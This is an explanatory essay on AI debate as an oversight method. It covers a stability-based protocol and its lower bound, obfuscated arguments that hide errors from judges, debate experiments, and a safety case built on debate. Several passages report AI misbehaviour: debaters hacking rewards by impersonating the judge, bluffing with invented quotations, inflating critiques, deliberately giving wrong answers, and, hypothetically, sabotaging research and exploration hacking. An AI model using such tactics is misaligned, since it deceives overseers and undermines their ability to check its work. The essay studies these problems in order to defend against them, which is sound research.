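At the start, Alice answers the main question. Everyone has already agreed on a rule for drawing a conclusion from subclaims, on a limit for ρ and on the number of levels, d. Each level has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. She loses immediately if the rule doesn't lead from these answers to the answer she gave for the claim.
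2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. She loses immediately if it exceeds the limit.
3. Bob picks a subclaim at random, with the probabilities from the dual, and it becomes the current claim.

After the last level, a person judges the current claim. Alice wins if her answer matches that judgement.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. If all her answers to the subclaims were true, the rule would have led to the true answer, so at least one of them must be false. Correcting all the false ones would reverse the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block B. The dual gives this block a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, since Alice passed the test. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability

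$$\frac{\sum_{i \in B} t_i}{\sum_j t_j} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

Alice must then defend a false answer one level further down, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels,

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

If Alice's answers are all true, she wins whichever subclaims Bob picks. She needs an argument that stays within the limit at every level, and she must know the answer to every subclaim in it, as in the 2025 protocol.

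Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to know or even suspect which answer is false. An obfuscated argument works by hiding the error from him, but here he picks at random, and the limit on ρ guarantees that his chance of missing the error isn't too high.

### A thousand debates or 9.5 billion leaves

If each claim has 99 subclaims, ρ is 4 and the tree has five levels, a false answer loses at least one debate in 4^5, or 1,024, on average. Catching it takes on the order of a thousand debates, or about 4,700 for a 99% chance. The full tree has 99^5 leaves, or about 9.5 billion, which is about two million times 4,700.

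If every claim in the same tree depends on all 99 of its subclaims, ρ is 99 and the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to one in 9.5 billion. Alice could hide one false leaf anywhere in the tree, and Bob would do no better than picking leaves at random.

The number of debates needed depends on the depth of the tree as well as on ρ. In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that stability trades off against compactness, and that the important thing is how fast the judge gains evidence about which debater is dishonest. For example, a tree with two levels and a ρ of 10 needs on the order of 100 debates, about a tenth as many as the tree with five levels and a ρ of 4. An honest debater can therefore use some fragile steps if they shorten the argument enough.

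These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. In that case, Alice never loses when she is honest, so a single loss proves that her answer is false. But if the judge makes a random mistake once in 1,000 decisions, an honest Alice would lose about one debate in 1,000, while a dishonest Alice who is caught only once in 1,024 debates would lose about two in 1,000. The judge could still tell them apart by counting losses, but would need more debates. The theory avoids this problem by modelling human judgement as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

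### What improved on the 2025 protocol

The new protocol covers the same class of problems as the 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, but gives stronger guarantees. The 2025 guarantee holds only on average over many questions, while in the new protocol every false answer has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of losing each debate, however unusual the question.

Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, the estimator's winning strategy depended on the prover's, so training had to let the estimator keep adapting. Bob's new strategy stays the same whatever strategy Alice uses. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical.

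Knowing more than Bob also doesn't help Alice, although that advantage could help a prover in the 2025 protocol. She can put the error anywhere, but Bob chooses only after she has committed to her answers, and the probabilities he uses guarantee a minimum chance of catching any decisive lie.

Both debaters have less to calculate. The estimator had to assign a probability to every combination of answers, and 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10^29 combinations. Bob needs only the weights. A simple formula gives them when the rule is a vote, but they could still be hard to calculate for an irregular rule with many subclaims. Alice no longer chooses the branch, so she doesn't have to work out which of Bob's estimates is furthest from the truth. The UK's AI Security Institute had listed the prover's need for accurate probability estimates among the open problems of the 2025 protocol.

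Bob now makes no counterarguments, and a simple program with a random number generator could often play his part. If he knows which answer is false, he can pick it so that Alice has to defend it at the next level, but the guarantee doesn't depend on his doing so.

### Why another protocol can't do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the work that any protocol of this kind requires. They make the task as easy as possible for the judge. Bob is honest and works with the judge, both see the whole argument tree, and they may question Alice as much as they like. Their only limit is that together they may consult human judgement at most m times.

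Suppose ρ is the same at every step of the tree. However the judge and Bob choose their questions, there is another pattern of human judgements that reverses the correct conclusion but changes their chance of accepting it by at most

$$\frac{m}{\rho^{d}}.$$

To be right at least 90% of the time under either pattern, they need at least 0.8ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 820 questions. The new protocol would need about 2,400 debates to catch a false answer 90% of the time, which is about three times the minimum.

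A conjunctive argument shows why the bound holds. A judge who asks about only a few of its steps will usually miss a single false one. The judge then gets the same answers as if every step were true, and Alice can say the same things in both cases. For other arguments, the proof puts the errors in a sensitive block that the judge and Bob are unlikely to ask about.

The limit m covers Bob's predictions of what people would say as well as questions to real people. The bound therefore doesn't rule out the 2024 protocol, in which the judge settles one disputed step. For the tree with 9.5 billion leaves, that protocol would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through all the leaves themselves.

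The bound also depends on two assumptions about the leaves. The first is that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters and judge can query but not examine. In the proof, people's answers can therefore change at any set of leaves while the rest stay the same. Real judgements are more regular. Someone who accepts at one step of an argument about ice that water pressure depends on depth will usually accept it at the next.

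The second assumption is that every leaf is a different question. If all 99 steps of a conjunctive argument depended on the same question, a single answer would settle them all. Honest arguments often reuse a few principles, so the number of steps can overstate how many separate judgements they require.

### An expert with one long argument

A physicist whose only argument for laypeople has 60 necessary steps does no better here than in the 2025 protocol. If the limit on ρ is 4, the physicist loses as soon as Bob calculates that ρ is 60, even though every step is true. Raising the limit to 60 would allow the argument, but checking it would then take at least 60 debates.

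Li and colleagues consider it natural to reject such arguments when the steps rest on imprecise human judgements. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only 55% sure of the conclusion, so the judge loses little by rejecting the argument. The loss is greater when the physicist has good reason to be almost certain of every step but cannot quickly convey that certainty.

Adding a second, separate 60-step argument leaves ρ at 60, even if either argument would be enough on its own. A liar needs only one false step in each, and Bob can do no better than choose one argument and check a random step. ρ allows for errors that a liar has placed. If errors were independent instead, both arguments failing would be much less likely than one failing. To bring ρ down to 4, the physicist needs an argument that survives unless about a quarter of its steps are wrong.

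For 60 steps, the debaters can write out the whole argument and use the 2024 protocol, provided that each step has a definite answer. The lower bound matters when a conjunctive argument is too long even for the machines to write out. Recursive debate was meant for these cases, but it saves no work under the lower bound's assumptions.

One way around the limit that Li and colleagues leave open is to use Bob's intelligence. He can solve the same problems as Alice, and a better protocol might let him exploit the limits on what she can compute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had tried this by letting Bob test Alice on problems whose answers he had planted, but this test works only for some kinds of problems. UK AISI has also asked for a protocol that restores counterarguments and cross-examination while avoiding obfuscated arguments.

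The other way is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. Classical proof systems gain much of their power by rewriting a computation as polynomials, so that "A and B" becomes A times B, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The checker can then test the result at random numbers, which is likely to expose even a single false step. But a person who can judge whether a contract clause is fair has no answer when an input is 7 rather than 0 or 1. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could be adapted to human judgement, because that would require something like reading the code behind it.

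A weaker kind of structure might be enough. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol for oracles that follow low-degree polynomials as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. If a model could learn the regularities in human judgement, a protocol might use them to rule out some of the arbitrary patterns that the lower bound depends on.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests instead using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. If 57 of the physicist's 60 steps were mathematics, Lean could check those 57, leaving a conjunction of three human judgements with a ρ of 3. One might be whether the equations describe the actual glass of water. A proof checker doesn't help with a long chain of judgements that nobody can state formally.

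## What experiments with AI debaters have tested so far

Li and colleagues proved limits that apply to the worst case, so researchers need experiments to learn how often real debaters encounter obfuscated arguments. Most experiments with AI debaters have instead measured whether a debate helps a weak judge pick the right answer. To detect an obfuscated argument, experimenters would need a critic that knows an answer is wrong, an argument long enough to hide its error, and a record of whether the critic found that error.

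They would also have to rule out judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right, for example with capital letters or an invented quotation. A better judge would solve that problem, because anyone who checked carefully could say what was wrong, but wouldn't help against an obfuscated argument, where nobody in the debate can point to the error.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

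Debate experiments between 2022 and 2024 mostly used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages such as science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and found no benefit. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments by professional writers. Judges with a few minutes' access to the story and some quotations from it got 74.8% of the questions right, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments.

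Later studies didn't let the judge read the story at all, but debaters could show them verified quotations from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used human debaters, many of them from a university debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models and selected the most persuasive of 16 arguments. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

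| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 76% | 54% |

In 2023 Anthropic trained a model to win such debates. When it trained the judge as well, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. To protect against obfuscated arguments, Anthropic's research plan allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a clear case. In this experiment, however, the judge always had to pick an answer, and the debaters never saw each other's arguments.

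These studies were unlikely to produce an obfuscated argument. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had the text, and they could read all of it. If one of them lied about the story, the other could usually find a passage that contradicted the lie. Honest debaters sometimes overlooked evidence they could have found in the text, and this contributed to 46% of the wrong verdicts in the human debates.

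Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone. Three rounds of argument worked no better than one. The debaters had not been trained to win, and their earlier training had rewarded honesty, which may have made them argue less forcefully for wrong answers.

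*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. This is good evidence that debate can help people with strong prior views, but it doesn't show whether a critic can find an error in a long technical argument.

### Training a model to win

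A model that is rewarded for winning may discover tactics that a prompted model wouldn't try. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting more reward without doing the task better.

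One model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who argues that it is wrong. A weaker model, which doesn't change during training, judges each exchange eight times. If it sides with Alice in six of the eight, she gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers know the correct answers and use them to track Alice's accuracy, but not to train her.

They also trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and was doing so in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

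With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. When the researchers rewarded her for correct answers directly, it reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the true answers:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 0.45.$$

The gain of two percentage points is small. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, because on questions without known answers, developers wouldn't be able to see accuracy falling and stop training in time.

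### A critic that needed a word limit

Bob also exploited the judge's preference for longer critiques. In early runs with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Bob could still reason privately at any length.

Even with the limit, Bob sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem instead of finding a mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, Bob mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

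In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues his case whether or not it is true. They accept that he may lie, since developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. But they worry that he also can't explain subtle flaws within the word limit.

The 150-word limit could also make obfuscated arguments harder to answer. Bob can point out one wrong step in that space, but he would find it much harder to explain why a solution with hundreds of steps is suspect when he can't say which step is wrong.

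In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported a similar experiment on easier problems, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The proposed solutions improved during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longest version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Solutions could still improve, presumably because correct ones remained more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. But because the critic attacked every solution, its attacks didn't indicate whether it had found an error, so these debates don't show how often errors stayed hidden.

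### Knowing that an answer is wrong and convincing the judge

Kenton and colleagues also ran two side experiments that bear more directly on the gap between what an expert knows and what the expert can show. In both, they trained Bob on fixed solutions from Alice, this time using the correct answers. Bob learned to say accurately whether each solution was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth.

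Other explanations for this result are at least as likely as the gap. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy to learn from. Bob's task was also harder than in an ordinary debate, because he had to defend Alice's correct solutions as well as refute her wrong ones.

Bob may also have known that an answer was wrong without finding the mistake, by solving the problem himself and getting a different answer. Similarly, a physicist can use the conservation of energy to reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the flaw in its design. The paper doesn't report how often Bob found Alice's first false step, so readers can't tell how often he missed the error and how often he found it but couldn't convince the judge. Competition problems also have solutions short enough to check line by line, which makes a strong case of obfuscation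 unlikely.

Alice also had little incentive to practise obfuscation. In another run, the researchers told her to give wrong answers. She complied at first, and once revealed this by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, she began to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problems was an easier way to win. She would have more incentive to obfuscate on problems that she can't solve, where the judge can't easily see that she has failed.

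### Weak judges with an untrained critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked at when a critic helps without any training. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of the model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the answer.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of separate scores for recognising right and wrong answers. This penalises a judge who approves every answer. If 60% of the answers are right, such a judge is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375.

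Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With five pairings, this is only a reasonable hypothesis. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics and found a benefit in five of eight pairings.

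The judges still relied heavily on the critic. In the strongest pairing of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it correctly identifies, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit may come from judges simply accepting the verdict of a better-informed critic.

Almost all of the effect came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. This limits what the study can show about obfuscation, which depends on claims that the debaters have not yet unpacked. The critic was also free to agree with the answer, and neither side gained anything by winning. Julian Michael, who co-wrote *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, commented that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. Elasky and colleagues replied that they hoped to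 train both cooperative and adversarial debaters.

### Choosing the most convincing of many arguments

Training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it in 2026 with best-of-N selection. A model writes many solutions, and the experimenters work out which would survive if they repeatedly drew n of them and kept the one the judge liked best. If the judge ranks 50 solutions from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), the solution with rank r survives with probability

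$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n.$$

The team generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for about $500 per question. One way to choose a solution is to draw n of the 50 at random, with replacement, and keep the one the judge likes most. With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the judge's favourite of the 50 has an 18% chance, and one of the judge's top ten is chosen 89% of the time. The same method can favour the critiques that do most damage to a solution.

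On coding problems, favouring the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Favouring the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on average, but the study covered only 28 questions, too few to detect small effects.

In one published example, an incorrect program used a simple formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique used a star with two arms of length one as a test case, but it contained a calculation error and confirmed the program's answer of 6. A stronger critique used the same star and gave 4 as the right answer, which reduced the judge's confidence in the program to zero.

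The right answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first tip, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other tip. So the program does fail on this input, and the judge reached the correct verdict because of a wrong calculation. A study that records only verdicts would count this as a success for debate.

The other program was meant to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a given amount of work. The strongest critique was right that the fault was in the program's search method, which can discard the cheapest mix. But it didn't include an input on which the program failed, and the attempt to find one contained some wrong costs.

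This resembles an obfuscated argument, but it is a weak example because a little more effort would expose the error. Suppose one machine handles five items at a cost of 10, and the other handles one item at a cost of 1. The lowest cost for five items is 5, but the program's search gives 10. A critic that could run code would soon find an input like this. To save money, Arcadia Alignment had turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic had to look for a counterexample in front of the judge.

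### A first trial of prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol in which one side estimates how likely each subclaim is to be wrong was designed with obfuscated arguments in mind. Guan and Hou built the first version with trained language models, using three models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. Larger models checked the final subclaims. Training aimed to bring the estimator's probabilities p close to the true values y, which are 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, by reducing the penalty

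$$(y-p)^2.$$

Neither side learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim above them. The estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that the main cause of the problem is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, rather than the use of small models. Models that can't split a claim sensibly fail before the incentives matter, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Their setup also trained the estimator directly on the correct labels, while in the original protocol it learns by losing bets to the prover.

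The trial provides little evidence about obfuscation either way. Guan and Hou kept the argument trees shallow to save computing time, which ruled out the long chains of dependent subclaims in which errors can go unnoticed. They also note that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation.

### Why the problem could have gone unnoticed

Under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving criticised the experiments since 2020 as weak, and he thinks this weakness has also limited detailed empirical work on obfuscated arguments. The 2026 experiments used much stronger models and real training, but his criticism still largely applies. They used questions with short solutions, and none recorded how often a critic knew an answer was wrong but could not find the error.

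Small experiments can also miss obfuscated arguments by chance. If 5% of questions allow an obfuscated argument, a random set of 28 questions has a 24% chance of containing none. A larger study may include a few such questions and still not reveal the problem, because a handful of wrong verdicts hardly changes the average accuracy.

Some rough arithmetic supports Barnes's call for well-trained judges who are almost always right, rather than judges who beat a baseline. Experimenters need about 250 judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 74% to 84%. But if judges are right in 59 debates out of 59, experimenters can be 95% confident that the judges' accuracy is at least 95%. Because this takes so few debates, each one could last for hours.

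A single wrong verdict would end that run, and the team would study the debate to find out why. The team came across obfuscated arguments in the physics trials of 2019 and 2020, which worked in much the same way.

### How to measure the gap

For every wrong answer, a better experiment would record whether the critic can tell that the answer is wrong, whether the critic can find the false step, and whether the judge rejects the answer. This would distinguish problems that a single accuracy figure combines.

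| Critic knows the answer is wrong | Critic finds the false step | Judge rejects the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The critic lacks the knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | No | The judge is too weak, or the other side has hacked it |
| Yes | No | No | The argument may be obfuscated |
| Yes | No | Yes | The judge took the critic's word or accepted a bad reason |

Experimenters could find out what the critic knows by asking it privately and rewarding it only for accuracy, as Kenton and colleagues did with Bob. They could then ask it to mark the first false step in the argument and check whether it marked the right one. The most important result would be the share of wrong answers that the critic confidently rejects without being able to find the false step. If that share fell quickly when the critic had more time or computing power, most of the cases would be weak.

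The experimenters must therefore know where each error is, even though the debaters don't. One simple way to ensure this is to use the interval argument about factoring and have the experimenters choose the two primes. This case would be useful only for checking whether the experiment can detect an obfuscated argument. The physics puzzles from the earlier trials would be a more natural case to try next.

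The dishonest debater needs serious training too. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* acknowledges that its judges may have done well partly because the human liars didn't find the best strategies. Anthropic has suggested testing debate with models that are already scheming against their developers. Guan and Hou would run tests with deep trees and hidden flaws last, once training works on simpler material. This order is sensible because a dishonest debater that can't build a coherent argument doesn't really test debate.

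The same experiment should include true answers with long honest arguments, to show how many of them judges reject along with the obfuscated ones.

Pfau's proposed debate about a textbook proof that the judge can't see would test these honest cases. The debaters know for certain whether the proof uses a given theorem, and the experimenters can check the answer in the book. If half the true answers are "yes", a judge who learns nothing from the debate will be right about 50% of the time. How far the judge's accuracy falls below 100% measures how much of their knowledge the debaters failed to convey.

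Experimenters would have to ban quotations from the proof, because a single line could settle the question. Pfau chose this kind of debate as a stand-in for advice on research decisions, such as which experiment to run next, where the reasons are largely a matter of taste.

In this design, as in the QuALITY studies, the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, so a judge might do badly only because they haven't seen it. Experimenters could check this by adding debaters who know the subject well but haven't seen the proof either. If those debaters usually guess correctly which theorem the textbook uses but still can't convince the judge, the problem is how much of their knowledge they can put into an argument, not the missing text.

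## How a judge should treat an argument too long to check

A judge who can't check a whole argument can still check a sample of its steps. How strongly an error-free sample supports the conclusion depends mainly on how many steps would have to be false for the conclusion to be false.

### Fifty checks or ten

Suppose a judge thinks a conclusion is equally likely to be true or false. The argument for it has 1,000 steps. If the conclusion is true, every step is true, and if it is false, exactly one step is false. The judge checks 50 steps at random and finds no error. These checks would miss a single false step 95% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the conclusion is true is now

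$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51.$$

To reach 95%, the judge would have to check 948 of the 1,000 steps.

Now suppose that the conclusion can be false only if at least a quarter of the steps are false. Ten random checks would miss all of those false steps at most 5.6% of the time (0.75 to the power of 10). Ten clean checks therefore raise the probability to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.056} \approx 0.95.$$

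In both cases the judge sees some correct steps and no errors. To know how informative this sample is, the judge has to know how the conclusion depends on the steps, which stability measures. A good track record raises the judge's starting confidence but doesn't make the checks more informative, so a judge who starts at 90% reaches only about 90.5% after the 50 checks.

People can easily read too much into a search that finds nothing. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in the model's answer rose even when that answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing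 to contradict it. They ended up right about 74% of the time, roughly what they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

The experiment didn't include a debate, in which an opponent might have shown the participants what they had missed. But an opponent can't point to the error in an obfuscated argument either.

### Accepting, rejecting and leaving a question open

The judge also has to consider what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the conclusion is true, accepting it is better than rejecting it when

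$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of accepting a false conclusion}}{\text{cost of rejecting a true one}}.$$

After 50 clean checks of the fragile argument, the left side is about 1.05, so the judge should accept the conclusion only if wrongly accepting it would be at most 5% worse than wrongly rejecting it. After ten clean checks of the argument that tolerates errors, the left side is about 18.

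During training, the judge's policy also affects which arguments the debaters learn to make. Suppose there are 100 long arguments in which nobody has shown an error. Forty have true conclusions and tolerate errors, 20 have true conclusions but are fragile, and 40 are obfuscated arguments for false conclusions.

| Policy | Result for the 100 arguments | What debaters learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the opponent shows an error | Accepts 40 false conclusions | To put errors where nobody can find them |
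| Reject unless the argument tolerates errors | Rejects 20 true conclusions | To look for arguments that tolerate errors |
| Abstain unless one side has proved its case | Leaves 60 questions open | To look for such arguments, but also to turn a loss into a draw |

The first policy would do worse as training went on, because debaters would produce more obfuscated arguments and the share of false conclusions would grow. A judge who still started from even odds would be too trusting.

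Abstaining avoids wrong verdicts, but it can reward debaters for creating confusion. Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win, 0 for an open question and −1 for a loss. A dishonest debater who expects to lose gains a point by making the question impossible to settle. Developers can prevent this by combining the second and third policies. In training, a debater whose argument is fragile loses. In use, the system reports that it has no answer rather than that the conclusion is false.

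Someone must then decide the open questions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that when a judge passes a case on, what matters is how well the whole system decides it. If the next person has less time than the judge had, abstaining hands them the problem without helping to solve it.

AI judges also have trouble abstaining when they should. Earlier work reviewed in the same paper found that large models tend to answer incorrectly instead of abstaining when they have too little information. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that confidently choose a side even though an important subclaim has evidence both for and against it. Because these judges are confident, telling them to abstain when unsure doesn't help.

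Length can make a judge reject too many arguments. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), an AI model could accept, reject or defer a decision on sequences of planned actions. Of the faultless sequences it did not defer, it rejected 16% of those with one action and 75% of those with eight. A judge with an independent 16% chance of a false alarm on each action would reject almost exactly the same share of eight-action sequences, since 1 − 0.839⁸ is about 75%. The model also became much worse at telling good sequences from bad ones between lengths two and eight, although this ability stayed flat on a second set of tasks. A judge who checks 50 steps therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms on each step, or false alarms alone will cause honest arguments to fail.

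### A correct warning that the judge rejects

Recent protocols are designed to reject fragile arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says that its protocol "errs on the side of safety" because the protocol can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones. Some true arguments are therefore rejected, but the designers expect training to make this less common. A debater who knows both a fragile and a stable argument for the same conclusion should learn to use the stable one, because the fragile one loses on average.

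These are good reasons when rejecting a claim leaves things as they were, but rejection often has consequences. Suppose a model predicts that a new pesticide will make a fishery collapse within ten years, and the prediction depends on every one of 40 steps through the food web. The model is right, but the judge rejects its argument as too fragile, and the company sells the pesticide. The judge found only that the model hadn't established its claim, but the company acts as though the claim were false.

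The developers could instead require a stable argument that the pesticide is safe, which would protect the fishery. But such an argument has to rule out every serious way the pesticide could do harm, so it will often be conjunctive too, and the judge would block many harmless pesticides. If farmers need this one to stop a crop disease, blocking it also does damage. If Barnes and Christiano are right that many important decisions have no robust justification, judges will often face this choice. Debate experiments so far haven't measured how many correct warnings a judge would reject.

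The judge can partly get around this problem by weighing the costs. If a collapse would cost 100 times as much as delaying sales for more tests, and the delay would prevent it, delaying is worthwhile whenever the warning is more than 1% likely to be true. The judge can therefore recommend more tests without accepting the warning.

However, if debaters were rewarded for every warning that led to a delay, they would learn to invent frightening arguments that nobody could check. Suppose that after such training only one warning in 100 is true. Fifty checks that found no error in a fragile argument would raise the probability that its warning is true from 1% to about 1.05%, which would barely justify the delay. The developers could act on unproven warnings without rewarding them, but then the model would get no reward for a correct warning, and training might teach it to stay silent.

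### Would the debaters have found an error?

A judge could avoid some of these losses by learning whether the debaters would have found an error if there had been one. Let f be the probability that the opponent would have found it. If the opponent finds nothing, the odds that the conclusion is true rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

If a 1,000-step argument has one false step, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If an expert opponent would have a 95% chance of finding an error but finds none, the judge's belief that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to 95%, even if the conclusion depends on every step.

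Bookkeeping shows how two arguments of the same size can differ in this way. Suppose a company's accounts contain 1,000 entries, and a single wrong entry would make the final balance wrong. A bookkeeper who has the bank's balance for each month would soon find any error, because they can find the first month where the accounts and the bank's balance differ and check only that month's entries. A bookkeeper who has only the bank's year-end balance may have to check all 1,000 entries.

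In her 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes hoped for a protocol that detects when the debaters could "easily identify which subtree contains a flaw if one was present". Such a protocol would separate these cases. She noted that even this wouldn't cover everything a model knows, because some of it may have no argument that people can understand.

The difficulty is that the judge has to know f, the probability that the opponent would find an error if there were one. Suppose the judge thinks f is equally likely to be 95% or 0%. If the opponent then points out no error, the judge's confidence that the argument is correct rises from 50% to only about 66%. Asking the opponent about f doesn't help much, because an opponent who wants to win will say that the error was too hard to find.

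The honest debater may be unable to prove otherwise. A bookkeeper with the monthly balances can show them to the judge, but one who spots wrong entries by experience can only say that these accounts look right. The judge then faces the original problem again, because the claim that somebody would have noticed an error is itself tacit knowledge.

The judge could test the claim by planting errors. If the experienced bookkeeper finds 19 of 20 wrong entries that the judge has secretly added to other accounts, f is probably high for errors of that kind. As with other track records, a dishonest debater may choose a different kind of error. The judge also has to understand the subject well enough to plant errors that are hard to find.

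### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, does what would take humans one or two weeks, and sends out a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

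The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use, because the developers keep training it through debate.
4. So few errors can't cause a disaster.

Obfuscated arguments would undermine the second claim, which depends on debate giving nearly the same answers as an imaginary process in which people judge every leaf of the argument tree. The first and third claims would then offer little protection, because a model that was very good at debate would also be good at obfuscation, and further training would keep rewarding obfuscation. The later protocol by Li and colleagues guards against this but accepts only stable arguments. The sketch lets a system give no answer when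 an argument is unstable, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

The first claim has a separate problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a model might never use a good objection, to keep people from learning about it. According to the sketch, we need evidence that the model isn't giving up large rewards this way, but nobody yet knows how to get it.

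The fourth claim limits the method to settings where a disaster would take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, about one run in nine million will contain at least ten. If the agent concentrates its errors in certain runs, up to one run in ten could contain ten errors with the same average. Developers therefore need to know how much errors can cluster as well as how common they are.

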